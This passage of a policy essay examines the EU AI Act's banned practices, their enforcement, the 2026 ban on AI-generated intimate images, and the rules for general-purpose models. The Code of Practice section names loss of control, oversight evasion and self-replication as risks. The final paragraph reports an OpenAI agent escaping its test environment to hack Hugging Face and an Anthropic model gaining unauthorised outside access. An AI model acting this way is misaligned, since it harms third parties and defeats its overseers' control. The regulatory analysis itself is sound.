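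Small harms to different people are harder to add up. The final text mentions groups. The Commission considers how many people are affected, but it also wants the effect on individuals to be significant in each case. A system that slightly misled ten million people might therefore escape the ban. Companies are also not responsible for effects caused by factors outside their control. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had criticised a similar exclusion in the proposal because it left out harms from how users treat each other, such as discriminatory ratings on dating apps.

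Their objection about existing law still mostly holds for shopping. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive already forbids traders to distort consumers' economic decisions, even if the harm isn't significant. Legislators increased the overlap by adding financial harm to the AI Act's ban. An authority pursuing the budgeting app might well find the older law easier to use. The ban adds more when nobody is buying anything, such as when a chatbot encourages a user to self-harm. It also lets authorities act against both the company that supplied the system and the one that used it.

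Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius saw no clear reason to exempt companies from the ban on social scoring, since losing access to deliveries, telecommunications or transport can hurt as much as losing a public service. The final text removes that exemption. They also feared that vendors and users would blame each other for the consequences of a score. The Commission says both must be able to justify the practice to the authorities, each within its own responsibilities.

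They were also unsure what counted as the same "context". Credit card records and welfare payments both involve flows of money, so a government could claim they share a context. The Act still does not define the term, and the Commission leaves it to case-by-case assessment.

### The Commission's examples

The European Commission issued its 135-page guidelines on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans began to apply. They cover each of the eight original bans, and the table gives one forbidden and one permitted example for each. "Permitted" means only that the ban does not apply, so other laws may still restrict the practice.

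| Ban | Forbidden | Permitted | What makes the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | A wellbeing chatbot that pushes users into excessive exercise without rest or water | An AI-run phishing exercise that tricks staff in order to train them | Likelihood of significant harm |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities | Advertising predatory loans to desperate people in poor postcodes | Targeting customers by their phone model or how often they travel | Whether the system exploits a specific vulnerable group |
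| Social scoring | Setting life insurance premiums from a customer's unrelated bank spending | Raising a driver's premium because a device in the car recorded speeding | Relevance of the data and a proportionate increase |
| Crime prediction | Predicting terrorism from age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status | Flagging suspicious behaviour in a crowd for an officer to assess | Facts about what the person is doing |
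| Face scraping | Collecting faces from social media so that clients can search for a match | Collecting faces to train a model that generates fictitious people | Whether the database can identify real people |
| Emotion recognition | Checking whether students are anxious during an online exam | Tracking students' eyes in the same exam to detect cheating | Whether the system infers an emotion |
| Biometric categorisation | Inferring someone's religion from their face or tattoos | Sorting patients' images by skin colour to help diagnose cancer | Whether the system infers a listed trait |
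| Live facial recognition | Police scanning a football crowd for anyone on a general watchlist | A hotel recognising its VIP guests | Whether the purpose is law enforcement |

Some of the Commission's examples rely on distinctions that do not appear in Article 5. The Commission says a call centre may use emotion recognition to train its staff if the personnel department never sees the results and they do not affect anyone's employment. Article 5 allows emotion recognition at work only for medical or safety reasons. A court might accept the Commission's reasoning that such training does not expose workers to their employer's power, but a company that relies on it is taking a risk.

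The guidelines also contain principles that lawyers could use to argue for either a narrow or a broad reading of a ban. The European Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly because they carry the highest fines. But it also wants them to read the medical and safety exceptions to the emotion recognition ban narrowly and to read "workplace" broadly enough to cover job applicants and volunteers, which widens that ban.

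In its guidelines, the European Commission listed the generation of child sexual abuse material by AI systems among the harms relevant to the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities. But in its 2026 review, it concluded that the ban did not cover such systems, because they do not manipulate the victims into harmful behaviour. The later reading fits the wording better, since the ban requires a system to distort somebody's behaviour. A victim or company that had relied on the guidelines would have been wrong about the law for more than a year.

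### Military and national security uses

The Act's exclusion for purely military, defence and national security uses depends on a system's purpose, so it can also cover private companies. The European Commission gives the example of a company that runs live facial recognition for an intelligence agency. The exclusion does not cover police work, even when it concerns threats to public security. The Act also applies to Europol and Frontex, the EU's own police and border agencies. A company that sells one product to both intelligence agencies and police forces must make sure it complies with the Act, but the intelligence agencies may still use it for national security without following the Act.

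The EU's Court of Justice has described national security as covering the state's essential functions and society's fundamental interests, including protection against activities that could seriously destabilise a country, such as terrorism. Road safety does not qualify, and the Court has also held that a government cannot escape EU law simply by saying a measure protects national security.

Even so, the exclusion removes whole practices from the bans, not just the difficult cases. An intelligence service could use AI to score citizens' loyalty or infer their religion from their faces without breaking Article 5. National constitutions and the European Convention on Human Rights would still apply, but people are unlikely to challenge a score they do not know about.

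### Texas and the developer's intent

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA) contains bans that depend on intent. The governor signed it in June 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. An earlier bill would have imposed EU-style duties on high-risk systems, but legislators dropped most of them and kept a short list of bans.

| | EU AI Act | TRAIGA |
|---|---|---|
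| Manipulation | Objective or effect; significant harm at least reasonably likely | System that "intentionally aims" to encourage self-harm, violence or crime |
| Social scoring | Public bodies and companies | Government bodies only |
| Discrimination | No general ban in Article 5 | Ban on intentional discrimination; unequal results are not enough to prove intent |
| Enforcement | National authorities | The state's attorney general |
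| Chance to correct a violation | No general right to one before a fine | 60 days before the attorney general can sue |
| Largest fine | 35 million euros or 7% of turnover | 200,000 dollars per violation that the company cannot correct, plus daily fines if violations continue |

Suppose a companion chatbot learns that dark conversations keep lonely users talking, and it begins to encourage some of them to harm themselves. Its developer never wanted this but did little to prevent it. The EU ban could apply because the harm is serious and the ban covers a system's effects even when nobody intended them. TRAIGA's ban would probably not apply, because it requires intent.

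A developer who deliberately builds a chatbot to encourage suicide breaks TRAIGA's ban even if the chatbot is too clumsy to influence anyone, because the ban does not require harm to occur or to be likely. Under the EU ban, an authority would have to show that significant harm was reasonably likely.

A rule based on intent gives honest developers more certainty, since they know what they are trying to build but cannot foresee everything a model will do. It also makes violations harder to prove. The Texas attorney general's power to demand information about a system's purpose and training data after a complaint may help, but a careful company will not write down that it wants to manipulate people. The bigger problem is that modern AI systems learn much of their behaviour in training, so a system may manipulate people without anyone having intended it.

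### Who enforces the EU bans

Each member state appoints market surveillance authorities, the kind of body that checks whether products on sale are safe. They can investigate on their own initiative or after a complaint, which anyone may file. If a case affects several countries, the authority must inform the other countries and the Commission, which can decide whether the system breaks a ban. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions. The Act gives the AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervisory powers over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

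Governments have organised enforcement differently. Denmark was one of the first to pass the necessary law, which gave the main role to its Agency for Digital Government from August 2025. Italy chose its National Cybersecurity Agency in September 2025, and Ireland divided the work among existing regulators. Spain had set up a specialised agency, AESIA, in 2023, before the Act was final. The deadline for appointing authorities was 2 August 2025, but the European Commission reported in May 2026 that countries were still appointing them.

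Governments also decide whether authorities may fine public bodies, and how much. This matters most for the bans on crime prediction and live facial recognition, because police forces are the main users. In a country that exempts its police from fines, an authority can still order them to stop a banned practice but can't fine them for it.

The European Commission has given two different dates for the start of enforcement. In its 2025 guidelines, it wrote that the rules on governance, enforcement and penalties would apply from 2 August 2025. In its 2026 review, it gave 2 August 2026 as the date for the rules on enforcement. The difference seems to come from Article 113, which sets the timetable for each chapter of the Act. The chapter on penalties and the duty to appoint authorities applied from August 2025. The chapter on market surveillance, which contains the authorities' powers to investigate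 and the right to complain to them, applied a year later, along with most of the Act.

From August 2025, a company could in theory be fined for breaking a ban, but the Act's procedures for establishing a violation did not yet apply. Authorities in some countries might have relied on national law or the EU's general rules for product checks. The Act's own enforcement system was not complete until 18 months after the bans took effect.

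People could also go to court during that time. The European Commission maintains the bans have had direct effect since 2 February 2025, so people can rely on them in national courts and ask for an injunction. But a worker would have to find out that an employer was analysing their voice for signs of anger, pay a lawyer, and persuade a judge to interpret a law that no higher court had yet explained.

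### The record up to December 2026

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly known fine, formal investigation or forced product withdrawal under Article 5, though a national authority may have opened a case without attracting much attention. In October, Euronews described incidents at AI labs as the "first enforcement test" of the EU's AI rules (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026), which suggests that there had been no prominent case about the bans before then.

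Those incidents probably fall under the separate rules for general-purpose models. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission's powers to enforce those rules took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros. A case against an AI lab under these powers would therefore provide little evidence of whether the bans work.

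It is too early to conclude that authorities are ignoring the bans. They had held their full powers for only four months, and some had barely been set up. The first large fine under the GDPR came almost eight months after that law began to apply, when the French data protection authority fined Google 50 million euros in January 2019. It took that long even though the authority had existed for four decades and had received complaints about Google in the law's first week.

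The bans also differ in how easy they are to enforce. To act against emotion recognition at work, an authority mainly has to show that the software infers emotions from biometric data and that an employer uses it on staff. To act against manipulation, it must show the technique, its effect on people's decisions, the likelihood of significant harm and a plausible link between all three. The first cases may therefore concern the simpler bans, even if manipulation does more damage.

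Without cases, there are no fines to show that the bans deter companies. The lack of known violations is also weak evidence, because companies may be obeying the bans, may be hiding violations or may never have wanted to use the banned practices. Better evidence would be a practice that existed before a ban and stopped because of it. Czech police, for example, switched off facial recognition cameras at Prague airport in August 2025 without anyone being fined. Similar evidence for emotion recognition would require knowing how many employers used it before February 2025 and how many of them stopped.

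## The 2026 ban on AI-generated intimate images

The first additions to Article 5 came in a law meant to make compliance easier for companies. The Commission proposed this law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025, mainly to delay the high-risk rules and cut paperwork, and the proposal contained no new bans. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, traces the ban on sexual deepfakes to the negotiating positions that the Council and Parliament adopted in March 2026.

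### From Grok to the final vote

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its built-in AI chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs that other people had posted. Grok often generated the images and posted them publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Its count included pictures of people in underwear and swimwear.

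X restricted the tool in January 2026 after an international outcry. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January, followed by the European Commission on 26 January and Ireland's data protection authority in February. The Commission relied on the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. None of the AI Act's eight bans clearly covered what Grok had done.

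Some governments wanted to fill that gap through the Omnibus. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) contains member states' written comments from late February. Spain proposed a ban, called it a "red line" and cited Grok as the reason, though it dated the episode to December 2024, apparently by mistake. France proposed two bans. Ireland was in favour but wanted careful drafting to avoid unintended effects, and Slovenia warned against duplicating existing EU law. Belgium supported Spain's aim as long as it did not delay the Omnibus. Finland opposed adding any bans, arguing that companies needed to know well before August 2026 whether the high-risk rules would be delayed.

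| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Omnibus without a new ban |
| Late December 2025 to January 2026 | Grok produces sexualised images on a large scale |
| 26 January 2026 | The Commission opens its investigation into X |
| Late February | Spain and France submit draft bans |
| March | The Council and Parliament each adopt a position that includes a ban |
| 7 May | Negotiators reach a deal |
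| 20 May | The Commission's review finds a potential gap in Article 5 |
| 16 and 29 June | Parliament and the Council approve the law |
| 27 July | The law enters into force |
| 2 December | The two new bans begin to apply |

The date of the deal comes from the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026), and the date of entry into force from A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

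In June, the European Parliament approved the Omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Members voted on the whole package, including the delays, so these figures do not measure support for the bans. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, said he was proud that Parliament had "fought for the ban". Governments can claim at least as much credit, since Spain was insisting on a ban a month before Parliament adopted its position.

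### Evidence and political events as causes

The Commission's review concluded that existing bans did not cover sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material. The Commission published it 13 days after the deal, when legislators had already agreed to ban both, so the published review cannot have persuaded them, though officials may have shared their findings earlier. In the review, the Commission still described the Omnibus as under negotiation, which suggests that it had written most of the text before 7 May.

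The Commission had evidence for the ban four months before it proposed the Omnibus, but it left the ban out. The incident reports it analysed ended in May 2025, and several respondents to its public consultation, which closed that July, had raised the problem of AI-generated nude images. Most of the governments it consulted in May 2025 saw no need to change the list of banned practices, but by March 2026 the Council wanted to extend it.

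The Grok episode was probably the most important change in those ten months. The evidence already justified a ban, but it had not led anyone with a vote to demand one. Even after the deal, the Commission's review referred only to a "potential regulatory gap" that needed further analysis.

France made the best legal case for the ban. It argued that the Digital Services Act covered the spread of child sexual abuse material on large platforms but not its creation, and that criminal law mostly acts after the harm is done. Neither would stop a company from putting a tool for making such material on the market. The same argument could be made about AI built to create malware, which the Commission left to existing law, but there had been no malware scandal comparable to the one over Grok.

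### What the bans cover

Point (ba) of Article 5 covers realistic intimate or sexually explicit material made without the explicit consent of the person depicted. Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material, as defined in the EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse. It can cover wholly synthetic material, and it applies regardless of a child's consent.

The Spanish and French drafts would have drawn the line in different places.

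| | Spain's draft | France's draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Realistic material showing people in intimate, sexual or other private contexts | Sexually explicit content made without consent; child sexual abuse material | Intimate parts or sexually explicit activities; child sexual abuse material |
| General image generators | Covered if they have the banned effect | Covered only if designed for the purpose | Covered if they lack adequate safeguards |
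| Harm | Significant harm at least reasonably likely | No threshold | No threshold |

France's version would probably not have covered Grok, because X could say that it had not designed Grok to undress people. Spain's version would have covered a system's effects as well as its aims, but authorities would have had to show that significant harm was likely. The final text drops the harm threshold and instead makes the ban depend on what the provider did to prevent the images.

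Under the final text, a company or person can break either ban in one of three ways:

1. A provider supplies a system whose intended purpose is to generate the banned material.
2. A provider supplies a system that can foreseeably and repeatedly generate it without significant technical modification, and that lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent this and to correct misuse.
3. A deployer, meaning a person or organisation that uses the system, does so for the purpose of generating the material.

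The ban on intimate images is narrower than the scandal that led to it. The recitals of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) exclude partially nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexually explicit activities. Many of the images Grok produced showed women in bikinis or underwear, so a tool that made only such images would probably be legal under Article 5. The ban also does not cover cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, or edits to an existing intimate image, such as a new background, that do not expose more of the body or change the sexual activity shown.

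Private users may be outside the ban too. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A teenager who uses AI to make a fake nude image of a classmate might therefore commit a crime under national law without breaking Article 5, although an authority could argue that abusing someone else is not a purely personal activity.

### A nudifier app and a general image generator

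The simplest case is a "nudifier", a phone app that turns a photograph of a clothed woman into a realistic nude. Generating such images is the app's intended purpose, so supplying it is illegal, however well its other features work. An authority does not have to prove that the app has harmed anyone.

According to the recitals, a system intended to make intimate images should have a way of reliably collecting and demonstrating the consent of the person shown. A box for users to tick, confirming that the woman has agreed, would probably not be enough, because a tick from whoever uploaded the photograph isn't reliable evidence of her consent. An app that verified her identity and recorded her explicit consent could be legal.

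General image generators are harder to judge because people mostly use them for harmless pictures. In the invented example below, testers use different versions of the same generator and try 1,000 times to undress an adult in a photograph.

| Version | Successful attempts | What the provider does | Probable status |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filters | 900 | Nothing | Banned |
| Filters on requests and finished images | 2 | Blocks abusive accounts and fixes reported gaps | Permitted |
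| Same filters, after users discover a wording that avoids them | 400 | Fixes the problem within two days | Permitted |
| Same filters and same wording | 400 | Ignores reports for two months | Banned |
| Downloadable version that a stranger has retrained to remove its safeguards | 900 | Cannot change copies that people have downloaded | Original version probably permitted; supplying the retrained one banned |

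The third and fourth rows involve the same generator with the same weakness and differ only in how the provider responds. A product can therefore become illegal without any change to its code.

The last row depends on whether the retraining was a "significant technical modification". Retraining a model probably qualifies, but it is less clear whether deleting a separate filter does if anyone can do it by changing one line of code. According to the recitals, which mention open-source releases, what counts as a reasonable correction depends on how the provider released the system. This protects developers who cannot recall copies, but it leaves a way for people to get an unfiltered tool.

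Users break the ban only if they deliberately make a prohibited image. An advertising agency may therefore use the unfiltered version to make pictures of furniture, even though the provider is breaking the law. The agency breaks the ban if it gets around the permitted version's filters to make a nude of an actress without her consent.

### A ban on missing safeguards

The rule for general image generators combines a prohibition with risk management. The European Parliament and Council of the EU did not want to stop companies from developing the ability to generate such images, so a system may have that ability if its provider reliably prevents people from using it in the banned way. Providers must therefore anticipate misuse, test their safeguards and keep improving them, much like providers of high-risk systems.

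Unlike the rules for high-risk systems, Article 5 does not require a provider to write technical documentation, register the system or complete a formal check before selling it. An authority judges the safeguards afterwards, and if it finds them inadequate, the provider faces the Act's highest fines, which exceed those for breaking the high-risk rules. A careful company will probably document its tests anyway, because it may need the records as evidence.

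This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's view that banned practices violate rights "by their inherent nature". A nudifier app fits that description because no filter could make it acceptable without defeating its purpose, but a general image generator does not, since it is legal with good filters and illegal without them. Legislators relied on this difference when they defended the bans as proportionate. They wrote that the bans only require providers of systems not intended to make the material to take reasonable and adequate measures.

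The new bans are the first for which Article 5 itself makes a provider's lack of safeguards part of the violation, although safeguards already mattered to the ban on manipulation. This is why people now discuss designing bans on other dangerous capabilities the same way.

### What counts as "reasonable and adequate"

Article 5 does not define "reasonable and adequate", so a company can fairly object that it risks a fine of up to 7% of its turnover without knowing how good its filters must be. The recitals partly answer this objection. Measures should be reasonable for the particular system, and they are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of generating it.

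The recitals also list examples of safeguards:

- removing harmful material from the training data
- training the model to refuse requests
- filtering prompts and finished images
- restricting how customers may use the system
- detecting abuse and acting on reports of it

These explanations help a company choose its safeguards more than they help it judge when those safeguards are sufficient. Article 5 requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, whereas the recital accepts a sufficient reduction, and neither gives a figure. Even a failure rate of two in 1,000 would produce 2,000 illegal images a day if users made a million attempts daily. The state of the art also changes, so a filter that is adequate in 2026 may not be in 2028. That is a reason not to put a fixed list of measures or a maximum failure rate in the law, but without them small companies have to guess what the largest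 ones will be able to do.

Testing is also difficult because a provider needs to show that its system does not generate child sexual abuse material, but generating such material is usually a crime, even in a test. The ban allows safety testing where national law provides a defence for people who handle the material legitimately. A company in a country whose law does not clearly protect testers may be unable to run the most direct test of its safeguards.

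The European Commission published draft guidelines on 2 December 2026, the day the bans began to apply, and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027, according to its *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. Companies therefore have to comply before the guidance is final. Legislators gave them just over four months to prepare after the law entered into force.

### Enforcement and small offshore sites

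National authorities and the Commission's AI Office both enforce the new bans. The AI Office supervises AI systems built into very large online platforms, so it would be responsible for Grok on X. National authorities would handle most small nudifier apps, whose developers may be anonymous or based outside Europe.

On the first day, the Commission also sent requests for information to Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta, asking how they prevent nudifier apps from spreading through their services. These requests are not findings of wrongdoing. The Commission sent them under the Digital Services Act because Article 5 is directed at suppliers and users of AI systems and does not clearly cover a search engine that links to such a system.

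For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography, including 46 women, or about one in six of the women in the Parliament. "Associated with" is a broad category. The researchers found manipulated images of eight members, all women, that were still online. Another 22 members appeared on "gateway" sites, which placed a link to a nudifier app next to a politician's biography or portrait.

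Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover gateway sites and the misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. They also want app stores, payment companies and web hosts to check whom they do business with. More broadly, they criticize EU law for setting no fixed deadline for platforms to remove AI-generated intimate images, while the United States and Britain require removal within 48 hours. The new bans may reduce the number of new images, but they set no removal deadline and do nothing about images already online.

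*AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), by INHOPE, an international network of hotlines for reporting child abuse material, makes a similar point about removal and adds that the law is "not a blanket ban on generative AI". It also describes a parallel change to criminal law, which Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed in June 2026. The change would update the 2011 directive to cover AI-generated material and systems designed or adapted to produce it. It still needs formal adoption, after which each country must write it into national law.

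### Why the ban passed in months

Negotiators agreed on the new bans a little over four months after the Grok episode began. The original eight bans took more than two and a half years from proposal to deal. Three circumstances help explain the speed.

The victims were easy to see and sympathise with. Anyone can understand the harm in a fake nude of a schoolgirl or a politician without studying an algorithm, but it took years to establish how the Dutch tax administration had treated the parents it wrongly accused of fraud.

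Hardly anyone defended the practice. Finland objected to the timetable and Slovenia was concerned about overlapping laws, but neither argued that nudifier apps were useful. Companies with general image generators had more to lose, but the final text lets them keep their products if they install good safeguards. As with several earlier bans, the wording gave legitimate businesses much less reason to resist.

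The third circumstance was that a suitable bill, the Omnibus, was already under negotiation and had a deadline. If legislators had not finished it before 2 August 2026, the high-risk rules would have applied on their original date. Finland feared that a new ban would slow the bill. Negotiators missed their first target of late April, but Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* attributes that delay to a dispute over product safety rules. The ban may even have helped the bill pass Parliament, because members who disliked weakening the AI Act could point to a way the bill made it stricter.

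All three circumstances existed to some degree in 2023. That September, more than 20 girls in the Spanish town of Almendralejo discovered that boys had circulated AI-generated nude images of them. Nobody powerful was defending nudifier apps, and legislators were still negotiating the AI Act. But the Act they agreed on in December only required people to label deepfakes. Parliament and the Council had settled their negotiating positions by September, which made it harder to add a ban. The Almendralejo images also came from an obscure app, whereas Grok was a well-known product on a platform that many European politicians used every day.

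## Why the most capable models are regulated and not banned

None of the ten bans forbids companies from building or selling a model because it has a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid. A separate chapter of the AI Act covers such abilities and requires developers to assess the danger, reduce it and report to the Commission. In 2023, legislators were still arguing about whether that chapter should exist, so they were far from considering a ban.

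### How models entered the law

The Commission's 2021 proposal classified AI systems by their intended purpose. A model that could write a cover letter or a computer virus had no single purpose, so the proposal had no rules for the model itself. The expert group's section on long-term risks, which might have started a discussion of dangerous abilities, had shrunk to a footnote two years earlier.

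EU governments began discussing how the Act should treat general-purpose AI before ChatGPT appeared. In November 2021, Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, suggested that general-purpose systems should mostly stay outside the Act. France took over the chair and proposed the opposite in May 2022. The Council adopted its position six days after ChatGPT's launch, too soon for the chatbot to have had much influence on it. The final rules were shaped later. *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Bertuzzi, 2026) explains that policymakers decided to cover the underlying models after the launch. *Premier décryptage du règlement européen sur l'intelligence artificielle (AI Act)* (Ho-Dac, 2024) similarly describes a category that legislators inserted late, under pressure from the rapid spread of generative AI.

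| Position | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | No specific rules |
| Council, December 2022 | High-risk requirements, adapted by the Commission, for systems that customers might use in high-risk ways |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Binding duties for all "foundation models", including reducing foreseeable risks and registering the model |
| France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Codes of conduct, with no penalties at first |
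| Final Act | Documentation duties for nearly all models; safety duties for the most capable |

In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Parliament's lead negotiators, Benifei and Tudorache, replied in April with ten other members. They wrote that they disagreed with some of the letter's more alarmist statements but shared its concern about the speed of development. They promised rules for powerful models and asked for an international summit, but did not take up the pause.

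### The dispute of November 2023

Model developers wanted the law to focus on how AI is used. In 2022, OpenAI told EU officials that its GPT-3 model was not itself high-risk, although customers could use it for high-risk purposes, *Time* reported in June 2023. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, then said two days later that it had no plans to leave.

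European companies objected too. In June 2023, more than 150 executives signed an open letter warning that Parliament's rules would damage Europe's competitiveness. One organiser was Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised the Paris start-up Mistral and owned shares in it. The German start-up Aleph Alpha also opposed strict rules for models.

By late October, negotiators were moving towards a compromise that would impose stricter duties on only the most capable models. France, Germany and Italy then opposed binding rules for any foundation model. Euractiv reported that Parliament's officials walked out of a technical meeting on 10 November in protest. About a week later, the three governments circulated a paper proposing "mandatory self-regulation", under which developers would publish descriptions of their models' abilities and limits and follow a code of conduct. The governments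 argued that the risk lay in how people applied AI and not in the technology itself. OpenAI had made a similar argument.

France and Germany each had a promising model developer and an obvious interest in protecting it, so their governments may have agreed with the companies without being persuaded by them. But Mistral's link to a former minister gave it unusually good access to government.

The December deal gave each side part of what it wanted. Parliament got binding duties backed by fines. The three governments got a code as the main way to work out what those duties mean, and a threshold for the strictest rules that probably excluded Mistral's and Aleph Alpha's models at the time.

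Neither Parliament's position nor the Council's contained a ban on any model capability, and there appears to be no public record of a negotiator proposing one. Someone may have raised the idea in a closed meeting, but so many drafts leaked that a serious proposal would probably have become known. Developers and three large governments would surely have fought a capability ban, but because apparently none was proposed, this case doesn't test the explanation that bans fail when powerful interests oppose them.

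### Which models count as posing systemic risk

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of its actual or foreseeable harm to society. The harm must also be able to spread widely through products built on the model.

A model enters this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act presumes this if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. For many language models, a rule of thumb gives the approximate total:

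training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the threshold. Training a model with half as many parameters on the same number of tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold.

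The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. Ho-Dac attributes this option to legislators' wish not to slow innovation. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, for instance because of its abilities or number of users, because computation is only a rough proxy for danger. A small model trained mainly on virology could be more useful to a bioterrorist than a much larger one that writes advertisements.

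The developer of a model in the category must meet the safety duties even if it releases the model as open source. The required tests include attempts to make the model misbehave. The Act sets no level of risk at which a developer has to stop.

### How a developer sets its own limits

The Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, fills in much of the detail. Independent experts drafted it with contributions from nearly 1,000 organisations and individuals. The European Commission describes it as a voluntary tool for showing compliance, but following it does not conclusively prove that a company has obeyed the Act.

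Its safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

The Code also lists abilities that can contribute to such risks, including evading human oversight, self-replication and automating AI research. Campaigners want to prohibit much the same abilities, but the Code calls for measuring them, partly because many have good uses. For example, it encourages methods that reduce biological risks without unduly weakening a model's value for medicine. A ban on biological knowledge would make that impossible.

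For each of the four risks, a signatory goes through the following steps:

1. It writes a safety framework that divides the risk into tiers. The tiers must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them.
2. It describes the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimates when its models will reach the next one. It also justifies why its criteria keep the risk acceptable.
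3. It tests the model and estimates the probability and severity of harm. Outside evaluators normally take part, with access to a version that has the fewest safeguards.
4. It compares the results with its criteria, leaving a safety margin for errors in the tests and for safeguards that people might get around.
5. It proceeds only if it finds each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. Before release, it sends the AI Office a report justifying that decision.

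Suppose a developer measures the risk of cyberattacks by letting its model attack 100 simulated company networks without human help. The figures here are invented.

| Tier | Networks breached | The developer's own rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–9 | Release with ordinary filters |
| 2 | 10–39 | Release with identity checks and monitoring |
| 3 | 40–69 | Release only to approved security firms |
| 4 | 70 or more | No release |

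A new model breaches 67 networks. The developer adds a safety margin of five, which brings the total to 72 and puts the model in tier 4. Under the Code, the developer must now keep the model off the market or restrict it as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the whole assessment before going any further. If the model were already on sale, the developer might have to withdraw or recall it. The developer retrains the model without some of the material on hacking. The new version breaches 52 networks, or 57 with the margin, so the developer can release it to approved security firms.

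A competitor with the same test could have set the tier 4 threshold at 90 and offered the original model to its approved customers. It could even have omitted any tier that rules out release, because the Code does not require a level at which no safeguards are enough. Both companies could be following the Code, though each would have to justify its choice to the AI Office.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it critical that companies set their criteria in advance, because this prevents them from adjusting their risk tolerance just before a release. The protection is limited, because the Code allows a developer to update its framework. The developer in the example could raise its limit from 70 to 80, but it would have to record how and why it made the change and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it. These requirements make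 a change made for convenience embarrassing and possibly hard to defend.

Developers also don't need outside evaluators for a model that is no riskier than an earlier "safe reference model". A model on the market before July 2025 can serve as the reference without going through the Code's full assessment, if the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

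### Who signed

Most leading Western developers signed the Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Large Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek did not sign either.

A company that refuses to sign still has to meet the Act's safety duties. It has to show in another way that it does, and the Commission may ask it more questions. Meta therefore avoided committing to this particular procedure, including the promise to proceed only when its own criteria are met. A court may eventually have to decide whether the Act alone implies such a promise.

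### The power to restrict or recall a model

The duties for new models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Models on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents and evaluate models itself. Under *Article 93*, it may then request, "where necessary and appropriate", that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer first, and the Commission can make any commitments the developer offers there binding.

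The Commission can fine a developer that ignores one of its requests. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, less than half the percentage for breaking a ban. On paper, a company that keeps selling a model after the Commission has asked it to stop therefore risks a smaller fine, relative to its turnover, than one that sells a nudifier app.

A recall also works only for models that run on the company's own servers, not for copies that people have downloaded.

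The Commission had reason to use its new powers almost at once. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 31 July, Foo reported for Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was discussing the incidents with both companies. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

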